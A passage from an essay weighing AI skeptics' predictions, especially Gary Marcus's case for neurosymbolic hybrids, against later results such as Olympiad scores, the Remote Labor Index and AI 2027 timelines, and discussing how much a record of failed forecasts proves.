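Marcus's main defence is that he described limits of scaling, and that developers got past them by adding something else. In May 2026, he called recent gains from code interpreters and checking tools a vindication of neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules for manipulating symbols.

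He had already argued for such hybrids in the 2022 Nautilus essay. His reasons were that neural networks were unreliable even at arithmetic, which ordinary software does perfectly, and that much human knowledge already exists in symbolic form. He cited a contest to play the dungeon game NetHack, where a purely symbolic program beat the best neural entries by three to one. He also named DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo as a successful hybrid, because it combined a neural network with a search through possible moves.

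AI results at the Mathematical Olympiad are a direct test of the defence. In 2024, DeepMind reached silver-medal standard with systems that wrote proofs in a formal language and had a program check each step, a hybrid of the sort Marcus recommends. The models that reached gold-medal standard in 2025 wrote their proofs in ordinary language, and OpenAI said its model used no tools. In this case, a general language model overtook the hybrid within a year.

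Alexander's 2022 test also involved no calculator, code interpreter or checking program. The newer model was bigger, and OpenAI had also trained it to follow instructions, but nothing about that training was symbolic in Marcus's sense.

Marcus's argument is stronger when applied to training. Reinforcement learning relies on programs that check answers, so conventional software contributes even to a model that later works without tools. This version of his argument implies that progress should be fastest on verifiable tasks, and so far it has been.

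The word "hybrid" can cover too many kinds of system. Engineers decided when and how AlphaGo would search, whereas the language model in a coding agent decides what program to write, when to run it and what the output means. If using a computer makes a model a hybrid, a mathematician with a laptop is one too, and the claim that AI would need symbols rules out almost nothing. A useful test would give each generation of models the same tasks with and without tools, then compare how much performance improved between generations in each condition.

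Someone deciding whether to spend another trillion dollars on larger data centers needs to know whether size or tools produced the gains. An employer who wants to know what an agent can do doesn't need to know this, because the agent comes with its tools. Marcus's defence is therefore a better reason to doubt that the trend will continue than to doubt what the systems have already done.

### Where skeptics were right and optimists wrong

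Some skeptical forecasts were correct but drew little attention because nobody disputed them. Marcus expected GPT-4 to make many reasoning errors, and OpenAI acknowledged at its release that the model made such errors and invented facts.

Marcus made a more useful forecast in May 2026, in which he specified a model, a test and a number. He wrote that Claude Mythos Preview would score under 20%, and perhaps under 10%, on the Remote Labor Index, the collection of freelance projects. He also expected no meaningful improvement in physical jobs. The forecast about the index is still open, but it is fairly safe. The best agent at the index's launch scored 2.5%, so Mythos could do seven times as well and Marcus would still be right. A score under 10% would support him more strongly, because time horizons had lengthened severalfold since the index's launch.

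Optimists have also made predictions that failed. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, and that hospitals should stop training them. Marcus opened his 2022 essay with this quotation and noted that AI had not replaced a single radiologist. Hinton's explicit prediction was about performance, not replacement, so the absence of job losses doesn't settle whether he was right. But Marcus also reported a consensus that radiology was harder for AI than it had looked, and advice to stop training radiologists only makes sense if replacement is close.

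The *AI 2027* scenario also erred, but in the opposite direction from the skeptics, by predicting faster progress than has occurred. When its authors graded its predictions for 2025, they found that progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted, and they later put the figure closer to 75%. An event that the scenario places two years after its start would take about 37 months at the first rate and 32 months at the second. This is a real error, but a much smaller one than that of Caplan, who allowed six years for something that took two months.

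Skeptics have mostly underestimated how soon AI would pass a test, while Hinton, on the other side of the debate, overestimated how soon a good test result would change a profession. Naam found the same kind of error in the original *AI 2027* forecast for real tasks. Both patterns fit Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between capability, reliability and adoption, since capability has advanced much faster than the other two.

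### How much the record proves

People who compile lists of failed predictions remember the spectacular ones, and such a list shows very little without the predictions that came true. If 90% of a good theory's predictions come true and its supporters make 50, an opponent can still expect to find five failures. Aschenbrenner's examples have this weakness because he chose them after the results were in. The tournament and the expert panel are better evidence because researchers fixed the questions beforehand.

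The failures also aren't independent, since several of the predictions above failed with GPT-4 or its immediate predecessors. Suppose each failure has a 10% chance under a skeptical theory and a 60% chance under a rival theory. One failure then favors the rival by six to one, and five independent failures would favor it by 6^5, or nearly 8,000 to one. But if all five predictions failed at once with GPT-4, they may count as little more than one failure, and the odds would stay much closer to six to one.

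Skeptics can add that most of the outcomes were answers to short questions, the kind of test they distrust. That is true of the juice, the moving table, the bridge and the programming problems. Another record score won't persuade someone who thinks such tests measure the wrong thing. But a skeptic who chose the test can't consistently make this objection. Marcus and Davis picked their prompts because they thought a good answer required understanding, and Caplan picked his exam because he thought it was hard to fake. If AI's failure on a question was good evidence that it lacked an ability, a correct answer must be some evidence that it now has that ability.

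The skeptics' record of predictions can't be used to judge objections that don't involve a forecast. For example, Marcus and Davis objected to METR's use of working time as a measure of difficulty. They pointed out that Bob Dylan wrote some songs in an afternoon while Leonard Cohen needed half a decade for "Hallelujah", and that nobody could say where songwriting belongs on the chart. They also complained that METR's social media posts had dropped the careful qualifications in its paper. Whether either point is correct depends on METR's method and its posts, not on how well Marcus predicted GPT-4. Nguyen and Fithian's later results support the objection to working time.

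The failed predictions do count against the theory that a network trained to predict text learns only which words go together. That theory led Marcus and Davis, LeCun, and Hofstadter to examples they expected to reveal a deep deficiency, but ordinary successors of the same models soon answered each one sensibly. A skeptic can defend the theory each time by choosing a harder example, but it becomes less credible when skeptics have to do this so often, even if all its failed predictions involved only a few models. The next claim that language models cannot in principle answer some short question deserves considerable doubt. These failed predictions hardly affect the claim that models can't yet finish a long project unsupervised, which rests on other evidence.
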